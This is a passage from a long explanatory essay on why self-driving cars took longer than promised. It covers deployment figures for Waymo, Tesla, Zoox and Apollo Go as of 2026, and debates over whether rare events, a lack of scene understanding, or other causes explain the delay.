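# Why self-driving cars took longer than expected, and what construction robots suggest about reliability in open environments

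## What was promised for self-driving cars, and what runs in December 2026

A self-driving car is a road vehicle driven by a computer. Engineers have experimented with the idea since the 1930s, and around 2015 most large carmakers and several technology companies told the public to expect such cars by about 2020. In December 2026, driverless taxis carry paying passengers every day in a number of American and Chinese cities and a few others, while nearly all other driving still has a person at the wheel. It matters exactly what came late and by how much, because people now cite the gap between forecast and result when they argue about how fast machines will take over other work.

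### What a driving system has to do

A self-driving car's computer repeats five tasks many times a second. It senses the surroundings, in most designs with a mix of cameras, radar and lidar (a device that measures distance with laser pulses). It locates the car, usually on a detailed stored map. It predicts what other road users will do over the next few seconds, plans a path that fits those predictions, and steers, brakes or accelerates to follow that path.

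Suppose a delivery van with its hazard lights on is blocking a self-driving car's lane. The sensors detect the van, the map gives the position of the center line, and the prediction software estimates that the van will stay put and an oncoming car will pass in four seconds. The plan is to wait for that car, cross the line to go around the van, and pull back in. An early mistake makes the later steps wrong too. If the system classifies the van as a car queuing at a traffic light, it will wait behind the van indefinitely.

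Sensing alone is difficult because low sun can blind a camera, and rain or smoke scatters the light that both cameras and lidar depend on. Steven Shladover, a transport engineer who helped found a research program on automated driving at Berkeley, argued that a driverless car therefore needs several kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, plus software that combines their data and isolates a faulty input (*‘Self-Driving’ Cars Begin to Emerge from a Cloud of Hype*, Scientific American, around 2021).

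Many cars on sale already have driver assistance, which can steer, brake and keep a distance from other vehicles while a person in the driver's seat watches the road and must take over the moment the software gets something wrong. In driverless operation, nobody in the car has that duty, so the system must handle its own failures and be far more reliable. Software that makes one dangerous mistake every thousand miles can be useful with an attentive driver. In a driverless taxi, which may cover more than a hundred miles a day, the same software would produce a potential crash about once a week per car.

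Brand names have obscured this distinction. Tesla sold a package called "Full Self-Driving" that needed constant human supervision. Shladover noted in Scientific American that the company's manuals and letters to regulators described it as driver assistance. Waymo, the driverless-car company that began inside Google, stopped using the term "self-driving" because of the confusion.

No company offers a car that can drive everywhere without a human driver. Each company sets an operational design domain, meaning the places, road types, weather and hours its engineers designed the system for. Two companies can therefore both truthfully advertise driverless cars when one covers a few quiet suburbs on dry days and the other covers a whole city around the clock. A company can also expand or shrink its domain. Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, but it halted all of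 them in November 2026 after a California ban (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

### From the first demonstrations to the missed dates

Good demonstrations of self-driving came early. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, started his account of the history with a truck that drove itself on roads at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986 (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel).

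*Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While* (Rinehart, 2024) describes how the modern race began with a prize from DARPA, the US military's research agency. In 2004 the agency offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could cross 142 miles of desert by itself. None of the 15 entries finished, and the best got about seven miles. A Stanford car won the rerun a year later. In 2007 the vehicles had to drive 60 miles in an urban setting, obey traffic law and merge with other vehicles. Google hired members of the Stanford team in 2009 to start the project that became Waymo, now a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

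Around 2014, a friend who worked on that project took Karpathy for a drive through Palo Alto. He remembers that the car drove perfectly, and he thought a product was very close.

So did the industry. Rinehart collects the dated promises:

- Elon Musk predicted in 2013 that Tesla would be making self-driving cars by 2016.
- General Motors said it would mass-produce cars without steering wheels or pedals by 2019, and Ford gave itself until 2021.
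- A senior vice president of Baidu, the Chinese search company, announced in 2015 that Chinese consumers would get self-driving cars by 2020. Toyota and Honda named the same year.
- John Zimmer, then president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, expected fully autonomous cars to provide most Lyft rides "within five years".

Every one of those dates passed without the promised product. Some of the promises were for private cars and others were for taxis. Taxi fleets eventually arrived, for reasons Shladover had given in advance. A taxi earns money all day, so it can carry expensive sensors, while a private car is used for only an hour or two. A fleet owner can also maintain the equipment and staff a center to help cars that get stuck.

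The industry began to retreat in 2018. By then, according to Scientific American, the heads of Waymo, General Motors, Ford and the truck developer Aurora were saying publicly that the technology would arrive step by step, starting in tightly restricted places. In March of that year, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety operator watched television on a phone. Investigators found that Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. Uber gave up its self-driving unit in 2020, and Lyft closed its own in 2021. Ford and Volkswagen stopped backing the self-driving company Argo AI in 2022. Rinehart cites an estimate that the industry had invested at least $160 billion by late that year.

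Cruise, the self-driving division of General Motors, lasted a little longer. In 2023, one of its driverless taxis in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet. California then suspended Cruise's license. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 and shifted the division to driver assistance. That left Waymo as the only large driverless taxi service in the United States.

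### What runs now

Waymo has grown quickly since. It opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026, and *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) puts the new total at 14 cities. Waymo does not publish exact fleet sizes, but a Bloomberg breakdown reproduced in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) adds up to at least 3,800 cars, including more than 1,200 in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa have only dozens each. The service areas in that breakdown range from 50 square miles in several cities to 350 in Phoenix and total a little under 1,600. In late October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 more square miles within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). It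 also plans to open in London, Munich and Singapore.

The best ride count comes from the California regulator's data. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyzed that data. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, which is about 357,000 a week and about 50% more than a year earlier. Fortune reported in November that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week nationwide. Herger's estimate of around four million rides a month is probably too high, because it starts from 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco Bay Area alone, while all of California, including Los Angeles, had fewer than 1.3 million a month in July and August.

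Tesla's service covers a large area with few cars. In November 2026 it carried riders in Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to Kothari in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a supervising driver still sits in each Tesla, so that service does not count as driverless. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*, found 34 cars in the whole Houston zone in October. Musk had planned to have 500 cars in Austin by the end of 2025; in June 2026 about 20 Teslas were running there without supervision, according to 刘 (2026) in *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*.

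The mileage is growing fast from this small base. Tesla announced in early September that its taxis had passed one million miles with no monitor in the car, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Waymo, by comparison, had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June. Tesla's purpose-built Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, began carrying passengers in Austin in September and in Dallas in November. In 2019, Musk thought such a car was "probably two years" away.

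Zoox, which Amazon owns, also builds a vehicle without manual controls, so it needed an exemption from federal safety standards before it could charge fares. It received one on July 30, 2026, the first such exemption for a purpose-built robotaxi, capped at 2,500 cars a year (Popa, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*, 2026). Until then, the public could ride free in parts of San Francisco and Las Vegas (Inland News Today, *Amazon’s Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas*, 2026). Zoox scheduled its first paid rides for Las Vegas in August. In September it added trips between the city's airport and the Strip, its first airport service (Fox Business, *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport*, 2026).

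Apollo Go, Baidu's taxi service, is the largest operator in China. On March 31 a system failure stopped at least 100 of its cars in traffic in Wuhan, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that China then suspended robotaxi authorizations for several months and resumed them in July. The cars returned to Wuhan in August, but only to outlying districts, away from the crowded center. Users posted on social media that the app took orders in one of those districts but no car came for a long time, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

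Baidu's third-quarter results, summarized in *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), list a "footprint" of 30 cities for Apollo Go, including places where the company is only testing, such as London and Hong Kong. Driverless service is growing in Shenzhen and in Dubai, where the fleet doubled during the quarter. Apollo Go drove about 34 million kilometers (21 million miles) in total in those three months. Waymo drove 33 million miles in California alone. Two smaller Chinese companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, also had driverless taxis in service by 2025.

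Driverless taxis came before driverless trucks, although Shladover had expected long-haul freight to lead because interstate highways have simpler traffic than city streets and trucks carry no impatient passengers. When Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025, with a handful of trucks, Waymo was already giving about a quarter of a million rides a week. Within weeks, Aurora put an observer back in the cab at the truck manufacturer's request.

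### Three meanings of "solved"

People who disagree about whether self-driving is solved often have different achievements in mind. The most modest is completing a trip, in at least one place, with a member of the public in the car and nobody at the wheel. In 2015 Waymo gave what it called the first fully driverless ride on public roads, and in October 2020 it opened a driverless service to the public. By that standard, the forecasts made in 2015 were roughly accurate about timing.

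Running a profitable service in many cities is much harder, and so far only the "many cities" part is in place. Karpathy told Patel in 2025 that Waymo and its rivals ran very few cars because the cars were unprofitable after counting the vehicles, their upkeep and the staff who help them remotely. "Very few" no longer describes a fleet of 3,800, but his point about money may still hold. Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 carried no rider, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter, as the company drove 18% more miles and gave 3% fewer rides. Some of the empty miles may come from expansion, with cars on the road ahead of demand or preparing new territory. By contrast, FintecDaily writes that Apollo Go's cars in Wuhan had each reached profitability, at a peak of 20 rides per car per day. Even when each car makes a profit, the company still has years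 of research to pay for.

The most demanding meaning of self-driving is driving wherever a person can. Karpathy uses this meaning and will consider self-driving done when people no longer need a driver's license. He objects to the statement that it "took a decade" because it has not happened yet. Nobody is close. Waymo's service areas, including the October additions, cover roughly one two-thousandth of the land area of the United States. Waymo's achievement is larger than that fraction suggests, since so many people live in those cities, but a teenager who passes the driving test in Tampa may leave for Montana the same day, even in January, and drive at night.

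The length of the delay depends on which promise is meant. Driverless rides in at least one place arrived with hardly any delay. A profitable business in many cities is about six years behind the promises and may be nearly here. Nobody can yet say how late a car that makes a driver's license unnecessary will be.

There are three competing explanations for the delay. The first is that roads produce a vast number of individually rare events, so developers still have most of their work ahead of them once a car handles ordinary traffic well. The second is that the cars lacked any general understanding of the scenes around them, which larger learned models can now supply. The third is that most of the delay came from the time and money it takes to prove a car safe, pay for a fleet and get permission to run it, rather than from the driving software.

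## The view that rare events cause the delay

A fleet of self-driving cars encounters thousands of ordinary left turns a day. It may drive for years before it encounters a motorcyclist lying in the road, a plane crossing the road, or a dog pulling on a leash too thin for a camera to detect. Each of these events is very rare, but there are so many kinds that some car in a large fleet is always encountering one. Statisticians call such a distribution long-tailed or heavy-tailed. People who blame these rare events for the delay think the early demonstrations looked so good because developers had mastered the common events first.

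### Why odd cases keep turning up

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, compares the problem to a lottery in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026). Someone who studied a million tickets to learn the payouts of the American Powerball lottery would see many small prizes and perhaps one of $50,000. They would almost certainly miss the most important outcome, the jackpot, because its odds are 1 in 292 million. Dying in a crash is about as likely, per mile driven, as winning that jackpot with three tickets.

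Strange objects are the simplest kind of "edge case", the industry's term for a situation that the training data covers poorly. Familiar things in an unfamiliar combination are harder. Suppose a person has one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign up, the car must wait until the worker turns it to "slow". Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but the right action depends on how they are arranged. Just 1,000 familiar things can form about 166 million groups of three, so no company can expect to record them all.

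Koopman therefore treats the number of edge cases as infinite for practical purposes. He thinks the realistic goal is to handle enough of them that the public will accept the remaining risk, which he says is "easily a decade away", if anyone can reach it. More training data may not fix even a known fault. He cites a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo teach its cars to stop for school buses.

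Koopman, however, counts every mistake by a car in working order as an edge case, on the grounds that better training would have prevented it. Under that definition, no failure could count against the theory that rare events cause the delay. Testing the theory requires measuring how rare an event is on the road separately from whether the car failed. School buses, for example, are common, so rarity would not explain a car's mistakes around them.

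### How fast new kinds of event dry up

In *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), Marcus Hutter of DeepMind worked out the mathematics for the simplest possible learner, which only memorizes. It handles kinds of events it has seen before and fails on every new kind, so its failure rate equals the chance that the next event is of a new kind.

We can model how often events occur by assuming that the k-th most common kind has a probability proportional to k^−α, where α is greater than 1. A smaller α gives a heavier tail. With α = 2, the tenth kind is a hundred times rarer than the first, and the thousandth is a million times rarer.

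A kind with probability p has a chance of (1 − p)^n of staying unseen through n events. That chance is close to zero when p is much larger than 1/n and close to one when p is much smaller, so after n events the learner has met nearly all the kinds more common than one in n and hardly any of the rarer ones. The boundary lies where k^−α equals 1/n, at about rank k = n^(1/α). The probabilities of all the kinds beyond that rank add up to a total proportional to k^(1−α), which is n^−(1−1/α).

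With α = 2 the exponent is −1/2, and Hutter's more exact version puts the chance that the next event is new at about 0.886/√n after n events. That is about 0.9% after 10,000 events and about 0.09% after a million. Each additional nine, meaning a tenfold cut in the failure rate, takes a hundred times as much data in total.

Learning a fixed list would be very different. If roads produced exactly 1,000 kinds of event, all equally common, the chance of meeting a new one would fall exponentially, and each nine would take about 2,300 more events, no matter how many nines the learner already had. Developers who expected steady progress after the first good demonstrations were in effect assuming that roads were closer to a fixed list.

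### The curse of rarity

Real networks improve on Hutter's learner by generalizing from one event to similar ones. But unlike his learner, they can train on a rare event and learn almost nothing from it. Henry Liu and Shuo Feng (2024), engineers at the University of Michigan and Tsinghua University, explain why in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*.

Training software runs a neural network on a batch of examples. For each example, it calculates a small change to every adjustable number in the network that would have improved the result. These changes are the example's gradient. The software averages the gradients over the batch, applies the average, and moves on to the next batch.

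Suppose one driving clip in a million contains a safety-critical moment. If each batch has 1,000 clips, about 999 batches in 1,000 contain no such clip. The uneventful clips still have gradients, which point in all directions. Liu and Feng assume that these cancel out in the long run as far as safety is concerned, but within a single batch they do not cancel exactly, and the remainder is noise. When a batch does contain a critical clip, the software averages that clip's gradient with 999 noisy ones.

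Liu and Feng's theorem compares two estimates of the useful change. The first averages the gradients of all the clips, and the second sets the gradients of the uneventful clips to zero. Both are correct on average, but if critical events have a probability of one in N, the variance of the first is at least N times larger. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of clips, so when critical events are one in a million, the first method needs at least a million times as many clips to be equally precise.

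The problem gets worse as the cars improve, because a safer car has fewer critical moments and so provides fewer examples of the situations it still handles badly. According to Liu and Feng, the standard techniques for unbalanced data usually cope with ratios of common to rare examples below a thousand to one, but the ratios in driving often exceed a million to one.

In a longer version of the paper from 2022, Liu and Feng point out that the network must train on near misses as well as crashes, because it has to learn what both successful escapes and failures look like. Even a recording of a crash may consist mostly of the time before the danger began. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive about 100 million miles to record one fatal crash.

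Liu and Feng do not think the shape of the tail matters much, because a road with only one kind of one-in-a-million emergency would also suffer from the curse of rarity. Their theorem does hold in that case, but a company that knew of only one such emergency could stage it on a test track as often as it liked. The long list of different emergencies rules out that solution, so the strongest case for blaming rare events depends on both their rarity and their variety.

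The theorem also assumes that an uneventful clip has, on average, as large a gradient as a critical one. Liu and Feng expect this to be roughly true early in training, when the network's weights are still close to random. Later in training, a network that drives well in ordinary traffic should have little left to correct there, so the noise should fade.

### Why ordinary driving stays noisy

*Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua, argues that the noise does not fade. Mobileye, a large supplier of driver-assistance systems, published the argument in May 2026. It assumes the heavy tail, and also that many different actions can be right in ordinary driving, while a recording shows only one of them.

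A driver coming up behind a slow truck may overtake or stay back, and either is fine. A network that has already learned that drivers overtake half the time has nothing more to learn about slow trucks. Yet each recording of a driver overtaking still pushes it slightly toward overtaking, and each recording of a driver staying back pushes it the other way. The pushes average zero, but the network still drifts in a random walk, and after T training steps the drift is proportional to √T. The drift spreads over the d dimensions of the input, so the part that disturbs what the network learned from any one rare event is about √(T/d).

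A rare event with probability p occurs about pT times, and each time it pushes the network in the same useful direction. The ratio of this signal to the noise is p√(Td). The network learns the event reliably only when this ratio reaches about 1, so T must be at least about 1/(d·p²). An event ten times rarer therefore takes a hundred times as much training.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua then bring in the tail. Let ε be the combined probability of all the events that the network has not yet learned. With a power-law tail, the event at the edge of what it has learned has a probability proportional to ε^(α/(α−1)). Putting that in place of p gives their bound:

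T ≳ 1 / (d · ε^(2α/(α−1)))

With α = 2, the data needed grows as 1/ε⁴, so each additional nine of reliability takes 10,000 times as much data. With α = 1.25, it grows as 1/ε¹⁰, and each nine takes ten billion times as much. These factors are the squares of the ones for Hutter's learner, which needs only one example of an event. A larger d lowers the total, but each nine still multiplies the data needed by the same factor.

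The proof covers a deliberately simple case, a network with one hidden layer that trains on one example at a time. In 90% of the examples, a coin toss decides the right answer. Each rare example has a fixed answer unrelated to the others, so learning one doesn't help the network with the next. Developers, however, hope that a large network will apply what it learns from one rare example to another. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks do even worse.

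They also offer the bound as an explanation for why large language models improve slowly. They say the error of those models falls as T^−0.1 or more slowly, which matches the bound at α = 1.25. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) give a reason to doubt this explanation in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*. They trained networks on artificial data built up in layers, as sentences are built from phrases and phrases from words, and gave some of the building rules a power-law distribution. The network's error eventually fell at the rate in Hutter's formula when it had to classify whole examples. But when it had to predict the next symbol, as a language model does, the layered structure set the overall rate, and the power-law distribution changed only the details of the curve.

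A driving network that predicts what happens next may be closer to the second case. If so, α alone is not enough to estimate how much data the next nine will take. Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the question. Its design uses end-to-end driving models (single learned networks that turn sensor data into a driving path) as parts of a larger system, and the argument weakens the case for rivals that mainly scale up one such network.

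### The march of nines

Karpathy reached a similar view from experience. In his interview with Patel, he called the work a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached the first nine, and each further nine takes as much work as the one before. He said his team at Tesla got through "maybe three nines or two nines" in about five years.

At that pace, each nine takes between 1.7 and 2.5 years, and five nines take between 8 and 12.5 years. A team that starts with a working demonstration already has one of the five, so it needs 7 to 10 more years. Counting from Karpathy's flawless ride in 2014 gives a date between 2021 and 2024, about when Waymo's service began to grow quickly. The match is encouraging but loose, because Karpathy was speaking roughly, from memory, about a different company.

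He also did not say what the percentages measure. If 99.999% is the share of rides without a serious failure, a company giving half a million rides a week would have five rides with a serious failure each week. If it is the share of miles, five nines means one failure every 100,000 miles. Liu and Feng's longer paper gives the American crash rate as about one every 530,000 miles, which is between five and six nines. A fatality rate of one in 100 million miles is eight nines, which would take 13 to 20 years to reach at Karpathy's pace.

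Each nine of reliability can take the same amount of work, even if rare events mean that it needs a hundred times more data than the last, provided the data grows exponentially. A fleet whose total mileage multiplies by the same factor every year takes the same time to collect each hundredfold increase in data, so the nines arrive at regular intervals.

Waymo's mileage allows a rough check. Its cars had driven 96 million rider-only miles by June 2025, according to EVMagz, and Waymo reports 271.3 million by June 2026. The total grew 2.8-fold in a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase would take 4.4 years. The table shows how strongly the answer depends on α.

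| α | Extra data per nine, memorizing learner | Extra data per nine, Mobileye's bound | Years per nine at Waymo's growth, memorizing learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 times | 1,000 times | 3.3 |
| 2 | 100 times | 10,000 times | 4.4 |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 1 million times | 6.6 |
| 1.25 | 100,000 times | 10 billion times | 11.1 |

Even the top row is slower than Karpathy's pace. To gain a nine every 1.7 to 2.5 years with α = 2, a fleet's total mileage would have to grow 6- to 16-fold each year. Waymo's growth was near the low end of that range in its early years. Its rider-only total passed one million miles in January 2023 and grew 271-fold in about three and a half years, enough for 1.2 nines at the same α.

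Recent growth looks less exponential. Waymo's cars added about 31 million miles in the third quarter of 2025, based on the total in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). They added about 44 million in the fourth quarter, 50 million in the first quarter of 2026, and 51 million in the second quarter. If the fleet kept adding 51 million miles a quarter, the next hundredfold increase in total miles would take about 130 years. Waymo has opened in more cities since then, but no company can multiply its fleet by 2.8 every year for long.

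However, rider-only miles are a poor measure of how much data a company can learn from, because developers also train on simulated miles and miles with a human at the wheel. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) mentions daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles. A new kind of event also doesn't always cause a crash, since a car can brake for an object it fails to recognize. Waymo already reports fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have, which would be hard to explain if every unfamiliar event led to a crash.

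The formula explains how news reports of bizarre failures can multiply while the cars become steadily safer. With α = 2 and mileage growing by a factor of 2.8 each year, the number of new kinds of event each car meets per mile falls by a factor of 1.7 a year, but the number the whole fleet meets rises by the same factor.

### A test on recorded driving

None of these arguments includes a measured value of α for events on real roads. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing them. It examines whether extreme maneuvers follow a bell curve, as many traffic simulators assume, or a power law.

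The researchers used recordings of human-driven and automated vehicles from the United States, Europe and China. A network predicted each vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead and estimated the likely size of its own error. The researchers then divided the gap between the real and predicted acceleration by that likely error. A slightly modified power law fitted the results well for both kinds of vehicle, with an average R² of about 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit. On average, gaps of more than five times the likely error were about 70,000 times more frequent than a bell curve would predict.

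Chen and colleagues also simulated traffic in which the vehicles' behavior varied according to either a bell curve or a power law. With the bell curve, simulated human drivers covered 35.3 million miles without a crash. With the power law, they crashed 3.1 times per million miles, compared with about 2 in reality. Simulated automated vehicles crashed 1.3 times per million miles with the power law, compared with 0.6 to 1.0 in reality.

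The factor of 70,000 probably exaggerates the difference between the two shapes. The power law that fits Waymo's recordings implies that misses are spread about twice as widely as the network predicted. A bell curve that wide would put about 1.6% of misses beyond five units, compared with about 3% for the fitted power law. The crash rates are stronger evidence, because the researchers did not adjust the model to reproduce them.

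The study supports the idea that dangerous behavior is much more common than a bell curve suggests. However, its results cannot be used to estimate α in the formulas above, because it does not count kinds of event. A car that brakes violently produces the same large miss whether it is reacting to something familiar, such as another car cutting in, or to a plane on the road.

### Producing rare events on purpose

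Developers can make rare events more common in the training data instead of waiting for them to happen. Under Mobileye's bound, the training needed to learn an event is inversely proportional to the square of its frequency in that data. If engineers have enough examples to raise an event's frequency from one in a million to one in a hundred, the network needs 100 million times less training to learn it.

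One way to get examples of rare events is to search existing recordings. Mobileye has built a tool called Meteor for this, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe in a companion post, *Driving The Long Tail* (2026). Ordinary training minimizes the average error, so a network can fail every time it meets a fallen motorcyclist and still score well, because they are rare. Meteor instead looks for the situation where the network does worst.

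Meteor starts from a single failure and proposes a cause in words, such as that the network misses pedestrians whose legs are hidden. It then searches millions of hours of indexed video for similar scenes, such as "feet hidden by car hood", and tests the network on them. If the network does clearly worse on those scenes than on average, Meteor adds them to the training data. This test filters out failures caused by a mislabeled clip or a freak image, because they do not recur in similar scenes.

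When the archive holds too few examples, a second Mobileye tool, Genario, generates artificial video of the same situation in snow or fog, at night, or on a different road. The company's posts include many examples from both tools but no figures for how much safer the resulting networks are.

Another approach is to use a program to find the driving software's weak points in simulation. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes ADV-0, which starts from recorded traffic scenes. An adversary program generates several paths for another road user, estimates which would lower the driving software's score most, and learns to produce more like it. The driving software then trains against these paths, the adversary searches for remaining weaknesses, and the cycle repeats.

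The researchers tried ADV-0 on two existing path-planning networks. In simulated tests, one network's crash rate fell from 35.7% to 26.3% of scenes and the other's from 39.6% to 30.5%. On a separate set of dangerous scenes from real recordings, other driving programs that had trained against ADV-0 had near misses in 63% of scenes, compared with 90% for programs that had trained only on replayed traffic. These test scenes are difficult, so the percentages don't measure crash rates on the road. Adding a nine of reliability means cutting failures tenfold, and these gains amount to about a tenth of a nine.

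All these methods are limited because a simulator contains only events that a person has thought of or a model can generate. ADV-0's adversary starts from a model of normal traffic and is penalized for straying far from it, so it can generate a more dangerous way to cut in but not a plane on the road. The ADV-0 paper proves that training against the adversary improves a guaranteed minimum level of performance in real traffic. But the proof assumes that real traffic stays close to the same model, and the events that worry Koopman are not close to it.

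Mobileye and Koopman disagree about how serious this limit is. Mobileye's Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the tail huge but "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools". However, Meteor can work only on failures it can name, and Mobileye concedes that nobody can realistically train against "black swans", its term for essentially unrepeatable combinations of rare conditions. Koopman expects artificial data to help with some combinations but thinks it will probably not be enough. In his view, the companies have already admitted this by employing remote staff to help cars in situations they cannot handle alone.

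The disagreement is about how much of the remaining danger comes from situations that can be grouped into named categories. If most of it does, each category that Meteor finds can cover thousands of cases, and progress could be far quicker than the table suggests. It would be useful to measure how often a fleet's new failures belong to a category that its developers had already trained on.

Human drivers are the hardest fact to reconcile with this argument. They face the same rare events, yet Liu and Feng note that they typically learn to drive in less than a hundred hours of training. Learners don't need to see thousands of fallen motorcyclists, because a driver who understands what a fallen person is doesn't need to have seen one in the road before. Liu and Feng accordingly list better reasoning and generalization among the possible solutions, alongside more data about rare events.

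## The view that the cars lack understanding, and the reply that larger learned models supply it

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who ran a research group at MIT and founded several robot companies, thinks self-driving cars lack the understanding that lets a person cope with an unfamiliar scene. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Missy Cummings, an engineer who advised the US road-safety regulator, agree. All three doubt that training on more examples will supply that understanding. Their opponents answer that large models trained on text and images from the internet now have much of it.

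### Why the vehicle ahead has stopped

In *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* (2017), Brooks described the narrow one-way streets around his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where nobody can get past a stopped vehicle. Whether a driver stuck behind one should honk depends on why it has stopped. A very gentle toot usually moves a driver who is texting, but it is rude if someone is helping a frail person out of a car at a care home, and useless with a delivery truck, whose driver may be inside a building getting a signature.

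The driver also has to decide whether to follow the vehicle once it moves. A garbage truck will stop again after a few yards, so Brooks takes the first side street. A delivery truck will probably go farther, so he stays behind it.

None of these cases is rare on those streets, and in each one the sensors detect a stationary vehicle in the lane. People tell the cases apart by small cues, such as the tilt of the texting driver's head, and by knowing what care homes and garbage trucks are for.

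In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes*, Marcus reprints a 2016 interview in which he used a parade as his example. A person who has seen few parades can still work out that many people are ahead and that it is best to wait. A system that has memorized examples may not recognize the crowd, because it doesn't look like the individual pedestrians in those examples.

In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) explains the difference using cognitive science's distinction between bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture of the world from the senses, and top-down reasoning, which fills the gaps from experience and expectation. When snow covers part of a lane marking, a driver sees the uncovered part and infers where the rest must be.

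Cummings ranks driving tasks by their uncertainty. Staying in a lane is a skill, and stopping at a stop sign means following a rule. Recognizing a stop sign half hidden by leaves takes knowledge, and dealing with several contradictory signs takes expert judgment. She argues that machine learning does well at the lower levels, where good sensors provide almost everything the system needs, but lacks the top-down reasoning needed for the higher ones. Engineers usually respond by collecting more pictures of partly hidden stop signs. She doubts that this is practical, because each new sensor or condition requires more data.

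One of her examples is a crash between a driverless shuttle and a truck. The truck driver was backing up slowly to get more room and expected the shuttle to back up too, as a human driver would have. The shuttle had no rule for this. But it also could not drive in reverse, so even understanding the truck driver's intentions perfectly might not have prevented the crash.

### What missing understanding predicts

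This explanation overlaps with the one based on rare events. Marcus calls his examples edge cases, and Brooks, replying to a commenter in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, attributed the delay in deployment to performance on edge cases. He also denied arguing that the cars need human-level general AI.

The two explanations still lead to different expectations. If the only problem is that some situations are rare, cars should become reliable at anything they meet often. If the cars lack understanding, they should also fail in everyday situations that any new driver would read correctly, and fixing one failure should do little to prevent similar ones.

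In a 2023 IEEE Spectrum article, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Cummings described two everyday crashes. In June 2022 a Cruise taxi stopped halfway through a left turn because its software predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn as well. The Prius was going too fast to turn, and it hit the taxi. In March 2023 another Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of a normal bus, and had rejected lidar data that showed the true position. A person who knows that some buses are longer than others doesn't need to learn to drive behind each kind separately.

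In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) describes an encounter with an empty Waymo outside his house in San Francisco in November 2025. A FedEx driver was loading a nine-foot pallet onto the lift at the back of a truck, and the load stuck out beyond the truck's side. The Waymo came down the steep street and began to squeeze past. Brooks walked straight at it until it backed off, but within a minute it tried again, and then a third time. He writes that "any human driver" would have seen what was going on and turned around.

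These cases fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for it. Critics picked them out, and a fleet as busy as Waymo's will make some foolish mistakes in ordinary traffic even if it is very reliable. A better test would compare how often the cars fail when they encounter something common, such as a parked delivery truck, and when they encounter something rare.

Some of the failures also have simpler explanations. Checking the Prius's speed against the sharpness of the turn would have exposed the Cruise error without any understanding of people's intentions. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, points out that bystanders have no way to communicate with a Waymo. A human driver on that hill could have rolled down the window and listened to him.

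Koopman's school buses are stronger evidence, because they are common and extra data did not cure the fault.

### From separate modules to one network

The modular design of early self-driving software helps explain why the cars missed the meaning of scenes. One program detected pedestrians, another tracked cars, another recognized when a traffic light turned green, and engineers decided what each program passed to the next. The output was typically a list of objects, each with a label, a position and a speed, and the planning software worked from this list without receiving the image.

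In Koopman's example of a construction worker holding up a stop sign, the list would contain a pedestrian and a stop sign in almost the same place, with nothing to show that the pedestrian was holding the sign. Engineers can add a label for "person holding sign", but only if they think of it first. A modular system can therefore lose the meaning of a scene that its cameras captured clearly.

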